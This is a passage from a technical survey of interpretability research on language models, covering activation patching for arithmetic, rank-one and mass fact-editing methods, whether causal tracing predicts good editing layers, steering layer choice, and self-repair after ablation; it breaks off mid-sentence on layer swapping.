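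When the answers match, the formula reduces to $\tfrac{1}{2}(x + 1/x) - 1$, where $x = \mathbb{P}_z(r)/\mathbb{P}_*(r)$. This is zero if the patch leaves the answer's probability unchanged and positive if the probability rises or falls. It measures the size of the change, whereas the original version measures movement towards a new answer, so their raw values are hard to compare. Comparing shares of the total effect is fairer. Stolfo and colleagues took $\log(\mathrm{IE} + 1)$ for every MLP output and calculated what fraction of the total came from the last token in the second half of the layers.

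| Model and task | Share, answers differ | Share, answers match |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, numerals | 40.2% | 4.4% |
| GPT-J, number words | 27.8% | 4.5% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 43.2% | 5.8% |
| LLaMA 7B | 36.1% | 7.5% |
| Goat (LLaMA fine-tuned on arithmetic) | 33.5% | 7.4% |
| Pythia 2.8B, three numbers | 13.5% | 6.7% |
| Pythia 2.8B, three numbers, after fine-tuning | 24.7% | 13.6% |
| GPT-J, retrieving a number from the prompt | 8.7% | – |
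| GPT-J, factual recall | 4.2% | – |

In the retrieval task, the prompt stated how many of an item a person had, and the model had to repeat the number. The late MLPs' low share on this task suggests that they do more for arithmetic than help output a number. For factual recall, the main effect was in early MLPs at the subject's tokens, which agrees with causal tracing even though these experiments replaced the subject instead of adding noise. The three-number results are less clear because, although fine-tuning raised Pythia's accuracy to about 40% and strengthened the late MLP site, over half of that site's share remained when the answers matched.

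Zhang and Nanda reproduced the pattern in GPT-J and found that the formula exaggerates the pattern's peaks. The probability of $r$ before patching is usually tiny, and dividing by it magnifies small differences. Raising the probability from 0.1% to 1% gives a relative change of 9, and raising it to 5% gives 49, although the two outcomes are only four percentage points apart. The location of a peak is more reliable than its height, since Zhang and Nanda still found a concentrated effect with probability and logit difference. For addition and subtraction, this effect was up to four times sharper with substituted numbers than with noise, whereas noise had given the sharper peak for facts.

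### Moving the numbers in two layers

The strongest later support comes from Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*. Instead of patching one site at a time, they removed most of the communication between tokens and checked whether the model could still do the sum. Their main case was Llama 3 8B adding three numbers, and they proceeded in three stages:

1. In the early layers, they replaced each token's state with its average over many sums containing the same token at that position. The state could still encode "this is the number 42 in an addition problem", but nothing about the other numbers.
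2. In the next few layers, the last token could read all the others, but the others could read only themselves and the start-of-text token.
3. In the remaining layers, the last token could also read only itself and the start-of-text token.

The averaging could cover the first 15 layers with little loss, but performance collapsed when it covered 16. The last token then needed to attend to the others in only two layers, 15 and 16. With these restrictions, the model still solved 99.5% of the sums that the full model solved. Stopping the last token from attending to the others in layer 15 of the otherwise intact model caused a large drop in performance on every arithmetic task tested, so this transfer is necessary as well as sufficient.

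This refines the earlier account by placing almost all of the calculation at the last token and showing that the model doesn't need to add the first two numbers at an earlier token and pass the subtotal along. The model kept 95.5% accuracy with 59 of the 64 attention heads in the two transfer layers removed. Three of the important heads each attended to a different one of the three numbers.

The result is weaker in the models that Stolfo and colleagues studied. In GPT-J, the transfer needed about eight layers (9 to 16), which overlap well with the attention layers found by patching, but the restricted model kept only 64.7% of the correct additions and 50.6% of the correct subtractions. Even in Llama, performance under the restrictions fell to almost nothing on word problems about cookies (0.5% for addition) and on short Python programs (0.1%). The calculation may still happen at the last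 token in these cases, but determining what to calculate evidently requires other communication between tokens.

*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) extended the module-level experiments to Llama 3 8B and 70B, OLMo 2 7B and Gemma 2 9B. In all four, patching particular attention outputs strongly affected which result the model favoured. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports that in GPT-2 XL, the numbers in the problem reach the last token, but the model lacks the distinct attention and MLP stages seen in models that are better at arithmetic and fails to produce the result.

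### One location, several possible computations

Beyond location, the matched-answer test shows that the late MLP outputs depend mainly on the answer. But many procedures would pass this test. An MLP could look up each pair of numbers in a table, or one group of neurons could estimate the size of the answer while another computes its last digit. In either case, the output would stay the same whenever the answer did. Stolfo and colleagues found that half of the 400 most influential neurons in layer 19 were the same for numerals and number words, while the overlap with factual recall was no higher than chance. This suggests that arithmetic has its own mechanism within a shared layer, but it doesn't show how that mechanism works.

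A sublayer can also write the answer without being necessary for it. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) describes an arithmetic model in which the layer-31 MLP adds strongly to the correct answer's score, yet removing it does little harm. The layer-20 MLP has only a weak direct link to the answer, and the paper classifies it as building latent arithmetic features.

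In mixture-of-experts models, layer-level patching scores for factual recall can be positive for two layers without revealing that the layers work differently inside. Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, restored MLP outputs at the last token and then the contributions of single experts. In layer 44 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, one of the 128 experts accounted for 51.4% of the layer's average effect. Inserting that expert's contribution from a different fact had almost no effect, so the contribution was specific to the fact. In layer 19 of Mixtral 8x7B, the expert they selected did worse than the other expert active on the same prompt, and only the pair that the model had chosen together stood out from other pairs.

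## Whether the layer that matters is the layer to edit

Meng and colleagues built rank-one model editing (ROME) on the assumption that the weights to change are the ones at the location where patching shows a model recalling a fact. They also used ROME to test their causal-tracing results. The edits work well, but later research found that causal tracing gives almost no indication of which layer is best for editing a fact.

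### How rank-one editing works

ROME changes only the output matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ of a single MLP, written $W$ below. It treats this matrix as a memory. The activations of the MLP's hidden neurons form a key $k$, and the MLP's output $Wk$ is the value stored under that key. For example, ROME could be used to make GPT-2 XL place the Space Needle in Paris.

1. Choose the key. Meng and colleagues put 50 short random texts in front of "Space Needle", record the hidden activations at the last subject token, and average them to get $k_*$.
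2. Choose the value. They use gradient descent to find a vector $z$ that produces the new answer when it replaces the MLP's output at that token. No weights change in this step. With $p$ as the prompt, $x_j$ as a random prefix and $o^*$ as the new answer, they minimize

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log \mathbb{P}_{m:=z}\left[o^* \mid x_j + p\right] + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\mathbb{P}_{m:=z}[\cdot \mid p'] \,\big\|\, \mathbb{P}[\cdot \mid p']\right)$$

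3. Insert the pair. The best $z$ becomes $v_*$. They then look for the matrix that returns exactly $v_*$ for $k_*$ while disturbing the stored pairs as little as possible, measured by squared error. The solution is

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

Here $C = KK^{\top}$, estimated from Wikipedia text, summarizes the keys already in use. The added matrix is a column times a row, so it has rank one.

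The formula also gives the effect on any other input. An input with key $k$ has its output shifted by $v_* - Wk_*$ times the fraction

$$\frac{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}$$

This fraction is 1 for the edited key and 0 for keys orthogonal to it under the weighting by $C^{-1}$. The edit is therefore much narrower than the whole layer. However, the key represents the subject and not the question, so in a prompt that starts with "The Space Needle", the same new value enters the stream whether the rest is about its city or its height. The second term in step 2 limits the damage by keeping the predictions for $p'$, "Space Needle is a", close to the originals.

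To evaluate edits, Meng and colleagues created CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 records, each with a false statement to insert. On 7,500 of them, ROME made GPT-2 XL prefer the new answer on practically all edited prompts and 96.4% of paraphrases. On prompts about similar subjects, where the answer should not have changed, the model preferred the true answer 75.4% of the time, down from 78.1% before editing. Fine-tuning a single layer did about as well on the edited prompts, but the model then preferred the true answer for similar subjects only 40.4% of the time.

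"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" tested ROME at every combination of layer and token. Edits generalized best at the last subject token and layer 18, close to the peak in MLP effects that causal tracing found around layer 17. The paper took this agreement as confirmation that the middle MLPs store facts.

### Spreading edits over several layers

ROME inserts one fact at a time, and its edits interfere with each other as they accumulate. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced MEMIT, a successor that inserts thousands of facts at once. They used the gap between ordinary tracing effects and effects with the MLPs severed to choose a range of layers to edit, which was layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J.

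For each fact, MEMIT first finds what the residual state at the last layer of the range would have to be to produce the new answer. It then edits the layers in order from the lowest. Layer 3 supplies a sixth of the required change, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. It recomputes the activations after each update because a change in one layer alters the inputs of the next.

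Within a layer, let the columns of $K_1$ be the new keys, and let $R$ contain the differences between the desired and current values. The update is

$$\Delta = RK_1^{\top}\left(C_0 + K_1K_1^{\top}\right)^{-1}$$

The matrix $C_0$ represents existing keys, and scaling it up protects old associations but weakens the fit to new ones. Unlike ROME, MEMIT doesn't require an exact match for each new pair.

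After 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, the model preferred the new answer on 98.9% of edited prompts and 88.6% of paraphrases. It preferred the true answer for 73.7% of similar subjects, down from 83.5% before the edits. Applying ROME 10,000 times in succession left all three figures near 50%, as random preferences would.

### Testing tracing against editing, fact by fact

In GPT-2 XL, tracing and editing results agreed when averaged across facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* whether a fact that traces strongly to a layer is also easier to edit there.

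They took 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly, traced each one through the MLPs in windows of five layers, and edited each one separately at nine different layers. Their main measure was the rewrite score. If $p$ is the new answer's probability before the edit and $\hat{p}$ its probability afterwards, the score is

$$\frac{\hat{p} - p}{1 - p}$$

A score of 1 means that the edit raised the probability to 100%. The correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, the default for ROME in GPT-J, and close to zero in most other layers.

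They then used regressions to predict the score. The choice of edited layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

The 94.7% is less impressive than it looks because most of the variance is probably the difference between layer 28, the last layer, and the others. ROME's average score was above 96% at every other layer tested. Layer 28 differs because nothing its MLP writes at the subject can reach the final position. Apart from that difference, ROME's scores varied little, so there was little left for tracing to explain.

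The broader experiments answer this objection fairly well. Hase and colleagues used four methods: ROME, MEMIT, and constrained fine-tuning of either one layer or five. They applied each to five problems:

- inserting a false answer
- restoring the answer the model gives when its input is noisy
- erasing the true answer
- strengthening the true answer
- forcing the true answer when the subject is noisy

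Across these combinations, the edited layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, leaving 41.5% unexplained. Adding tracing effects as a predictor explained at most another 3.2 percentage points. The conclusion held for paraphrases, similar subjects, GPT-2 XL, a second dataset and localization by zeroing representations.

The one partly successful case was forcing the model to give the true answer when the subject is noisy. With fine-tuning, tracing explained about 3% more of the variance in this case, compared with 1.5% in the other experiments. The task has little practical use, but it is the most similar to causal tracing, which also starts from a noisy subject and tries to raise the probability of the true answer. Hase and colleagues attribute the stronger relationship to the noisy input, because it made little difference which answer was targeted or whether its probability was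 raised or lowered.

Tracing could still be useful for editing despite these results. The regressions test whether a fact's own trace adds information once the layer is known, so a trace averaged over facts could still identify a reasonable region to edit. Hase and colleagues credit tracing with drawing attention to the last subject token, where ROME works better than at other tokens. Their evidence also covers only short factual prompts, MLP edits and models of up to 6 billion parameters.

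### Why a good edit can miss the traced layer

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that other layers add to the residual stream. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They find this surprising because swapping a transformer's layers usually does great damage, which suggests that it matters where information enters the stream.

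The result is less puzzling given how ROME chooses its value. A tracing effect depends on the difference that the model's own computation produced at a site. ROME isn't limited to that difference, because it uses gradient descent to search for any vector that leads the later layers to the new answer. A layer that contributed nothing to the original fact can therefore be a good place to edit if later computation is sensitive to changes there.

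Tracing tests which existing activations can restore an answer, while editing tests which weights can be changed to produce a different one. Hase and colleagues warn that a successful edit may therefore add no evidence that a fact was stored at the edited layer. This weakens the confirmation that Meng and colleagues drew from ROME, but it does not explain why edits worked best at the last subject token.

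Causal tracing also can't separate carrying a fact from storing it, because a restored state may hold what weights in earlier layers produced.

### Separating the carrier from the source

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, intervene on weights instead. They take a base model and an instruction-tuned version with the same architecture, copy the weights of one component from the tuned model into the base model, and run both on the same input. Let $F$ measure how closely a residual state matches a direction associated with following the instruction. The effect of component $c$ is the share of the gap between the models that its weights close:

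$$E_w(c) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{F(\text{base with tuned } c,\, x) - F(\text{base},\, x)}{F(\text{tuned},\, x) - F(\text{base},\, x)}\right]$$

The toy network from earlier sections shows why this can disagree with activation patching. Suppose the tuned model is the original network, and the base model is identical except that layer 1's MLP adds nothing. With a starting value of 1, the tuned model outputs 2 and the base model outputs 2/3. Copying layer 2's attention output from the tuned run closes the whole gap, but copying layer 2's attention weights closes none of it, because both models have the same ones. Only copying the weights of layer 1's MLP makes a difference.

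Sun and colleagues found a similar separation in Llama 3.2 3B on a task that required answering in English capital letters. Activation patching ranked middle-layer attention heads highly, while weight patching ranked early-layer MLP neurons highly. Removing a few of the top heads badly damaged performance, but restoring only those heads recovered little. The early neurons did better on both tests. Sun and colleagues interpret the neurons as sources of the instruction signal and the heads as collecting and routing it.

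They also used their weight-based scores to decide how much each of several specialized models should contribute to each component of a merged model. This gave the best average performance among the merging methods they compared, which suggests that localization can guide weight changes when it is done on weights. But they scored single heads and neurons, and the method requires two models that differ in the behaviour of interest, so the result doesn't yet show that layer-level scores can be used to choose where to edit a fact.

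### How researchers choose layers now

Causal tracing remains common in editing work. *Moir* (2026) selects the adjacent layers with the largest total tracing effect in each model. Other researchers use tracing to suggest a region and then measure edits directly. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) used a severing test to identify layers 3 to 10 of Gemma 2 2B and compared eight candidate layer ranges on the same 1,000 facts.

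Measuring edit success directly is safer than relying on causal traces, partly because traces can change with the prompt's wording. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traces the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris to layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the prompt. In *Editing Common Sense in Transformers*, Gupta, Mondal and colleagues (2023) found a larger mismatch between the traced layer and the best layers to edit. They used GPT-2 XL, fine-tuned to judge whether statements such as "A man swallows a paintball" are plausible. At the object's last token, tracing effects peaked at layer 12, but editing layers 3 to 5 worked best on one dataset. They treat the layer range as a setting to tune.

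The gains from better layer choice may be modest. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared editing the last three layers of a Gemma 3 model with editing traced layers. Editing the traced layers raised success on the edited examples only from 94.77% to 95.22%. The score on a finer test of generalization improved from 70.90 to 75.01, but the score on the matching test of side effects worsened from 19.83 to 17.43.

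*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* shows that an edit can fail even at a suitable location. The models it studies fill in masked tokens over several steps. MEMIT edits worked best in the early-to-middle layers at the last subject token. This region overlapped with the one identified by tracing but did not match it exactly, so the researchers chose layers by measuring how well edits worked.

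Edits with one-token answers succeeded, but performance fell sharply for longer answers. To insert "Inter Miami", the method optimized the edit with both answer tokens masked. During generation, however, the model may fill in "Inter" first and then predict "Miami" from a partly completed answer, a case the optimization had not included. Optimizing for partly completed answers as well restored much of the lost performance. The standard benchmark, CounterFact, had largely hidden the problem because about 98% of its answers are a single token for LLaDA, one of the models tested.

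Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, made a large improvement by changing the update instead of the method for locating facts. They collect keys for 100,000 facts to preserve in a matrix $K_0$ and compute a projection $P$ for which $PK_0 \approx 0$. Any update of the form $\Delta P$ then leaves the outputs for those keys almost unchanged:

$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 \approx WK_0$$

With $K_p$ holding the keys of earlier edits, the full update is

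$$\Delta P = RK_1^{\top}P\left(K_pK_p^{\top}P + K_1K_1^{\top}P + I\right)^{-1}$$

| Llama 3 8B after 2,000 successive edits | New answer preferred | New answer preferred, paraphrases | True answer preferred, similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 7.85% | 10.58% | 89.48% |
| MEMIT | 65.65% | 64.65% | 51.56% |
| AlphaEdit | 98.90% | 94.22% | 67.88% |

The protection is far from complete, as the last column shows. It applies to the sampled keys, and the method also allows changes in directions that those keys use only slightly. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) confirmed the main editing results but found that the advantage did not carry over evenly to newer model families.

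### Choosing a layer for steering

Steering also tests whether a causally important layer is a good place to intervene. A researcher adds a vector to the residual stream while the model runs, leaving the weights unchanged. Researchers usually choose the layer by trying many and keeping the one that works best. Sun and colleagues did this for the instruction directions in their weight-patching experiments. They measured how much of the accuracy gap between the base and tuned models each injection closed, and found that the best layers were in the middle-to-late part of Llama 3.2 3B.

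In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) tested function vectors, which represent a task such as naming a country's capital. For each layer, Nadaf took the average final-token state on prompts with worked examples and subtracted the average on prompts without them. Adding a multiple of this difference to a new prompt can make the model perform the task. Nadaf tested 12 tasks on six models, with eight prompt templates per task, and reported the best accuracy over all layers and steering strengths, so the figures show what steering can achieve with a well-chosen setting.

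The best layer to steer was often much earlier than the layers where the answer becomes readable. In the Llama 3.1 8B base model, injecting the capital-city vector at layer 4 gave 88% accuracy. When Nadaf applied the output matrix to the unsteered residual states, the correct token was among the top ten for at most 5.6% of examples. That peak came at layer 32, so choosing the layer by looking for a readable answer would have meant steering far too late.

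Nadaf also patched residual states between runs steered with vectors from the right and wrong templates. The table compares the layers where patching first restored at least half the accuracy with the average best layer for steering.

| Model | Patching | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 12–18 | 11.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 24–32 | 11.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B, both versions | 22–36 | 21.3 |
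| Mistral 7B, both versions | 14–22 | 13.2 |

The steering average falls below the patching range in every row. The gap is small in three rows but at least 12 layers in the instruction-tuned Llama, although Nadaf describes the two measurements as converging. A later residual state also includes what earlier layers have computed from the steering vector, so it can restore the answer without being a good place to inject that vector. Patching may give a rough starting region, but it can't replace a sweep over layers.

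### When a layer is precise enough

A whole layer is usually a precise enough target when the goal is to change behaviour and the researcher can measure the result directly, but the intervention still has to be selective. That selectivity comes mostly from the key in ROME and MEMIT, and from the direction of the vector in steering. Mueller and colleagues therefore seem right that full layers may suffice for editing, but mainly because edits can work at many layers, which is a poor reason to trust the causal map.

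Identifying a layer is too imprecise to show that an edit has removed a fact. If the edit works by overriding information in the residual stream, the old association may remain in the weights even after the model's answer changes.

High success on the edited prompt can also hide serious side effects, as these examples show.

| What to measure | Intervention | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | Constrained fine-tuning of GPT-2 XL | New answer preferred on 99.1% of edited prompts but 48.7% of paraphrases | Meng and colleagues |
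| Similar subjects | Fine-tuning GPT-J | True answer preferred for 10.3%, down from 83.0% | Meng and colleagues |
| Previously correct answers | Fine-tuning GPT-2 XL on plausibility errors | 55.25% became wrong | Gupta and colleagues |
| Generated text | Fine-tuning GPT-J on 10,000 facts | Entropy score fell from 622 to 294, a sign of heavy repetition | Meng and colleagues |

Direct editing methods need the same checks. In one of Gupta and colleagues' experiments, editing at the verb corrected 87.92% of GPT-2 XL's errors but preserved only 58.15% of the neighbouring judgments that should have stayed the same. Accuracy on statements that explain the corrected judgments, such as "Legs are needed to kick ball", remained at 31.13%.

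The number of edits matters as well. Suresh and Hariharan found that AlphaEdit was stable up to 3,000 successive edits but deteriorated after about 5,000. Large-scale editing also harmed the models' performance on general language tasks and their refusal behaviour. Testing only the edited facts would not reveal either problem.

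## What removing a layer shows when other layers respond

Removing a layer's output alters the residual stream that every later layer takes as input. The resulting change in the model's output combines the loss of that layer with the responses of all later layers, so it is not a simple test of whether the model needs the layer.

This happens even in the toy network from earlier sections. In the clean run, layer 2's attention contributes 3 directly to the output, and layer 3's MLP subtracts a third of that, which leaves 2. If a researcher sets the attention output to zero, layer 3's subtraction disappears as well, so the output falls by only 2, from 2 to 0, although the attention sublayer contributed 3.

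Researchers call this gap self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define it as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the right answer's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the ablated component's direct contribution. For the toy network this gives $-2 - (-3) = 1$. The name suggests a reaction to damage, but layer 3 follows the same rule in both runs and subtracts a third of whatever it reads. Researchers disagree about how much of the self-repair in real models is of this kind.

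### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts. For each attention and MLP output at the last token, they compared two measures of importance: the output's direct contribution to the logit of the model's top answer, and the change in that logit when they replaced the output with its value from other prompts and let all later layers respond. They call this change the layer's total effect, which is different from the gap between a clean and a corrupted run.

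They expected the ablation to do at least as much damage as the layer's direct contribution implied, since it also removes input that later layers might need. For most prompts and layers, it did less damage.

To find out why, they ablated one layer at a time and remeasured the direct contribution of every later layer. In one example, ablating layer 18's attention output substantially increased the direct contribution of layer 20's attention output, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. Many of the late MLPs lowered the top answer's score in the intact model but lowered it less after the ablation, much like layer 3 in the toy network.

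Together, these responses restored about 70% of the lost logit at the middle layers, where they were strongest. The paper also reports that layer 23's direct contribution explained 92% of the variance in compensation across prompts. This means that the two rose and fell almost in step, not that the model recovered 92% of the loss. At every layer past the thirteenth, the fitted compensation was less than the loss.

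After ablations in early layers, other attention layers accounted for more of the compensation, but by layer 23 almost all of it came from MLPs subtracting less than they did before the ablation. Calling all of this compensation the Hydra effect therefore overstates how often another attention layer replaces the missing one.

*Interpretability in the Wild* suggested that self-repair comes from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network. Chinchilla also self-repairs but was trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for self-repair, though it may still add redundancy in GPT-2.

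Comparing a layer's direct contribution to the answer with the effect of ablating it can detect repair only where the layer's output directly favours the answer. The comparison therefore cannot detect repair after an early layer is ablated. Early layers contribute almost nothing directly, yet ablating them does great damage because later layers depend on their output.

### Normalization and opposing neurons

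Rushing and Nanda removed single attention heads instead of whole sublayers, and used general text instead of factual prompts. They found self-repair in several model families, but it was incomplete on average and varied widely between tokens. Sometimes later components restored nothing, and sometimes removing a helpful head raised the right answer's score.

Part of this repair needs no later attention or MLP sublayer. Before computing the logits, the model divides the final residual state by a scale $S$ that is proportional to the state's length. A head often writes in a direction that other components also write in, so removing it shortens the state. The new scale $S'$ is then smaller, and everything left in the stream counts for more:

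$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Suppose the answer's logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and removing the head makes $S/S' = 1.02$. The first term adds 0.30 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's contribution because it applies to the entire logit.

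The cleanest evidence comes from the last layer of Pythia-160M, where attention and the MLP run in parallel, so only normalization can respond to a missing head. Rushing and Nanda examined one such head on the 2% of tokens where it contributed most. The normalization scale shrank on 90.66% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with outputs from unrelated text, on 98.75% when they used the average output, and on all of them when they used zeros. Across models, normalization restored about 30% of a head's direct contribution. They treat this figure as rough because they had to cap each token's share between 0 and 100% to keep extreme values from dominating the average.

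Rushing and Nanda traced another part of the repair to MLP neurons that oppose earlier signals. In the last layer of Llama 7B, which has 11,008 neurons, the most responsive neuron often restored at least 10% of the contribution lost when one head was ablated. In the model they examined most closely, most of the top neurons lowered the right answer's score before the ablation and lowered it less afterwards. But the top neurons differed from prompt to prompt, and none was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of the tokens tested. They concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

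### Released opposition or a backup that switches on

A single ablation can't show whether a sublayer has stopped subtracting or started adding. In a variant of the toy network, layer 3's MLP adds 1 if the final position's state falls below 1 and otherwise does nothing. Removing the attention output lowers the output by 2 in both networks, and layer 3's contribution rises by 1 in both. The two networks respond differently when the attention output is scaled to intermediate strengths.

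| Strength of layer 2's attention output | Layer 3's contribution, original network | Layer 3's contribution, backup version |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | −1 | 0 |
| 50% | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0% (removed) | 0 | 1 |
| −100% (reversed) | 1 | 1 |

The standard example of a backup comes from indirect-object identification in GPT-2 small, where three attention heads called name movers copy the right name to the output. When Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the right name's lead over the wrong one fell only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers held these backups at their original outputs, the lead fell by a further 0.57, so the backups' increased contribution had preserved part of the lead. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as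 expected from their separate effects.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that what looks like a backup switching on is usually the release of an opposition that was there all along. Instead of deleting a signal, they varied its strength. They gave Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B pairs of statements that differed in one fact, and measured how strongly each model favoured the correct verdict of true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried 53% to 57% of the effect. Let $a$ be such a neuron's activation on a statement, $a'$ its activation on the partner statement and $m$ the midpoint between them. The researchers set the neuron to

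$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}(a' - a)$$

The dose $\lambda$ is 1 in the clean run, 0 when the neuron no longer distinguishes the two statements, and −1 when it has the partner's value. At each dose they measured how much a later unit $r$ supported the correct verdict. Between −1 and 1, its contribution was close to a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later units, and 68 had a slope $\gamma_r$ reliably different from zero. In 52 of these the slope was negative, so the unit's contribution rose as the signal weakened. They call these 52 units counterweights and the 16 with positive slopes relays. The contribution of one counterweight in Gemma, summed over true and false statements, rose from −2.1 in the clean run to about +1.1 when the main neurons had their partner values. Layer 3 of the original toy network also opposes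 the signal at full strength and supports the clean answer once the signal reverses.

The researchers fitted the lines at three doses and tested them at two doses in between. At those two doses, the lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model. A unit with a sharp threshold would have produced a bend. The slopes also tended to be larger where the later unit's weights were better aligned with what the main neuron writes, which is consistent with the two being coupled before any intervention.

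This view of ablation also helps explain why self-repair is so noisy. Setting a neuron to zero corresponds to a dose of $2m/(a'-a)$, which differs from prompt to prompt, so the same ablation can be a very different intervention on two prompts. If the neuron is at 1 on one statement and −1 on its partner, zeroing it removes the signal exactly. If it is at 6 on one and 4 on the other, zeroing it on the first is a dose of −5, a reversal five times the size of the original signal.

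Normalization explained at most 4.5% of the response in this study, far below Rushing and Nanda's 30%. The two results are compatible because Ahmad and colleagues checked only one counterweight in each of three models, and they swapped activations instead of deleting them. A swap inserts a signal of the opposite kind, so it doesn't necessarily shorten the residual state. They say that their check doesn't cover deletions.

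They make a stronger case that the response is graded and already present than that it is opposition. A negative slope only means that a unit contributes more as the signal weakens. In Mistral, one attention direction classed as a counterweight had an intercept of 0.302 and a slope of −0.083, so it already supported the verdict in the clean run. The backup heads in GPT-2 small also contributed before the ablation. Ahmad and colleagues tested ten heads from that circuit, and the seven that followed the linear law all had negative slopes. Some components that earlier researchers called backups may therefore have been contributing all along, by an amount that depended on the signal that was removed.

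Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, found evidence for both accounts in the same model. They removed heads that retrieve the right name and divided the repair exactly into contributions from heads known to suppress names the model is about to predict, from all other heads and MLPs, and from normalization. With ten heads removed from GPT-2 XL, the repair totalled 0.97 logits. Weaker suppression supplied 0.32 and the other heads and MLPs 0.51, leaving about 0.14 for normalization. The 0.51 may include some reduced opposition from components that the researchers had not classed as suppressors, so the split doesn't show how common true backups are.

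The amount of repair also changed with model size. When Gupta and colleagues removed 0.5 logits of direct contribution from Pythia models, the 410-million-parameter model restored slightly more than was removed, while the 12-billion-parameter model restored only about 0.12 logits. One reason is that the small model's suppressing heads had been subtracting 1.1 logits before the removal, compared with 0.2 in the large model, so they could restore more by suppressing less. These results come from a single retrieval task, but they are a reason not to assume that a repair rate measured in a small model also holds in a large one.

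### From neurons to whole layers

The units in the dose study are single neurons, single output channels of attention heads, and similar directions in the weights, rather than layers or whole sublayer outputs. The count of 68 out of 81 therefore does not show how many layers behave linearly. A layer can contain units with opposite slopes. In layer 24 of Mistral, for example, one neuron has a slope of −0.093 and another has +0.042, and these would partly cancel in a measurement of the whole layer.

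Deleting a whole sublayer is also a much larger change than moving one neuron between two values it normally takes. The straight lines already failed for most units beyond a dose of −1, and a layer-level ablation changes many signals at once by unknown amounts.

The argument about dose does carry over to layers. Removing a layer tests only one dose, so it can't show whether later layers were opposing the signal, would replace it if it were missing, or both. There is some evidence that layers also respond proportionally, since McGrath and colleagues found that compensation closely tracked the lost contribution across prompts. But that comparison is between different prompts, and scaling one sublayer's output up and down on the same prompt would be a better test.

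### Skipping and swapping layers

To skip a layer, a researcher passes the residual stream straight from the layer before it to the layer after it. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, did this mainly with Llama 3.1 70B on ten school maths problems, and repeated the main tests on other Llama models and on Qwen 3. Let $c^{(l)} = a^{(l)} + m^{(l)}$ be what layer $l$ normally adds to the stream, and $\bar{c}^{(l)}$ what it adds after an earlier layer has been skipped. They measured the relative change

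$$\frac{\lVert c^{(l)} - \bar{c}^{(l)} \rVert}{\lVert c^{(l)} \rVert}$$

and took its maximum over positions and prompts, so that a rare but strong dependence would still appear.

Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed what many later layers added to the residual stream. Skipping one in the second half affected later layers much less, but mattered about as much for the model's current prediction. Csordás and colleagues infer that the late layers work largely independently of one another, each adjusting the next-token probabilities using information already in the stream.

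They then skipped layers only at earlier tokens and measured the effect on later ones. Skipping layers in the second half had almost no effect, except for a few near the top. Some decline is built into the architecture, because later tokens don't use the last layer's output at earlier positions, but the architecture doesn't require the decline to begin halfway up. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models of protein sequences, where skipping late layers often had only a minor effect on the remaining computation.

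This seems to conflict with the Hydra effect, in which layers well past the middle respond to each other's removal, but the two studies used different models and measures. Csordás and colleagues measured the change in a layer's whole output, whereas McGrath and colleagues measured the change along the one direction that raises the top answer. A late layer's output can therefore change little overall and still compensate for an ablated layer. For example, if the output has length 100 and shifts by 3 along that direction, the relative change is only 3%, but the shift could offset most of what the ablated layer had contributed.

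Swapping helps separate what a layer adds from when it adds it. Write $f$ and $g$ for what two neighbouring layers add to a stream $h$. In the normal order the result is

$$h + f(h) + g\big(h + f(h)\big)$$

and after the swap it is

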